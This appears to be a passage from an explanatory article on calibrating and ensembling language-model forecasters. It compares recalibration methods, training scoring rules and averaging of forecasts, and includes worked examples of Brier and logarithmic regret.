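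With less data, a smoother adjustment may be safer. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared dozens of adjustment methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. Smooth adjustments, such as fitting a line to the log-odds, generally beat methods that sort forecasts into bins. They judged each method by the change in a proper score, because an adjustment can improve calibration while blurring distinctions the model had learned. They didn't test language models that forecast news events.

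If a trainer plans to recalibrate, it makes sense to compare scoring rules after that step. *Rethinking Early Stopping*, by Berta and colleagues, cites a 2021 finding that changing a classifier's training loss can improve its calibration before recalibration but not after it. If the same is true of language models, the calibration advantage of the log-trained models in the three-seed experiment might largely disappear. Berta and colleagues also found that calibration error and refinement error are lowest at different points in training, and that stopping when refinement error is lowest and then recalibrating gives lower test losses.

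Recalibration is least reliable for rare events. If a model forecasts 1% and the true frequency is 2%, it takes about 800 resolved questions with that forecast for the gap to reach twice its standard error. Recalibrating all topics together can also miss offsetting errors. A model that gives 20% for both elections and wars, when the true rates are 10% and 30%, looks calibrated if there are equally many questions about each. Recalibrating each topic separately would fix this, but would leave fewer questions for each adjustment.

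### Combining models trained on different rules

Turtel and colleagues suggest combining models trained on different rules, since their errors may partly cancel out. They haven't tested this. Forecasters A and B show how it could work:

| True probability | 2% | 18% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A says | 2% | 18% | 50% | 50% |
| B says | 10% | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 6% | 14% | 45% | 55% |

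The average has a Brier regret of 0.0021, compared with 0.0050 for A and 0.0032 for B. Its logarithmic regret is also the lowest of the three. But a user with a threshold of 5% would now act needlessly on the 2% events, which A alone would have prevented. The averages are still wrong by four or five percentage points, but since each kind of event now has a different forecast, recalibration could restore all four true probabilities.

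Averaging works here because A and B use different information, which may not be true of models trained on different rules. In the earlier three-event example, the logarithmic and Brier models' forecasts were too high for the same two events and too low for the other. Averaging those forecasts gives a Brier regret of 0.0046, between the two models' individual regrets. Recalibrating either model would fix all three errors, because both rank the events correctly.

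*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that averaging ten forecasts did far better than a single forecast, with diminishing returns after the first few. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more to an ensemble than a stronger one that duplicates the others' information. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) measures how far pairs of AI forecasters disagree as part of studying which models should get weight in an ensemble. Using different base models or news sources may therefore add more variety than changing the scoring rule.

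In the five-rule experiment, the median of five forecasts from the Brier copy scored 0.1610, the best result in the study and a baseline for a mixed ensemble to beat. For all five trained copies, however, the medians had slightly higher calibration error than the individual forecasts, although the smaller number of forecasts could explain some of the difference. A mixed ensemble would probably need recalibration as well.

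Turtel and colleagues also propose training a model to combine the forecasts. That model would need its own reward, so the trainer would again have to choose a scoring rule.

A fair test of mixing rules would compare five forecasts from one model with one forecast from each of five models trained on different rules. It would also include five models trained on the same rule with different random seeds. Otherwise, a gain from mixing training runs could look like a gain from mixing rules.
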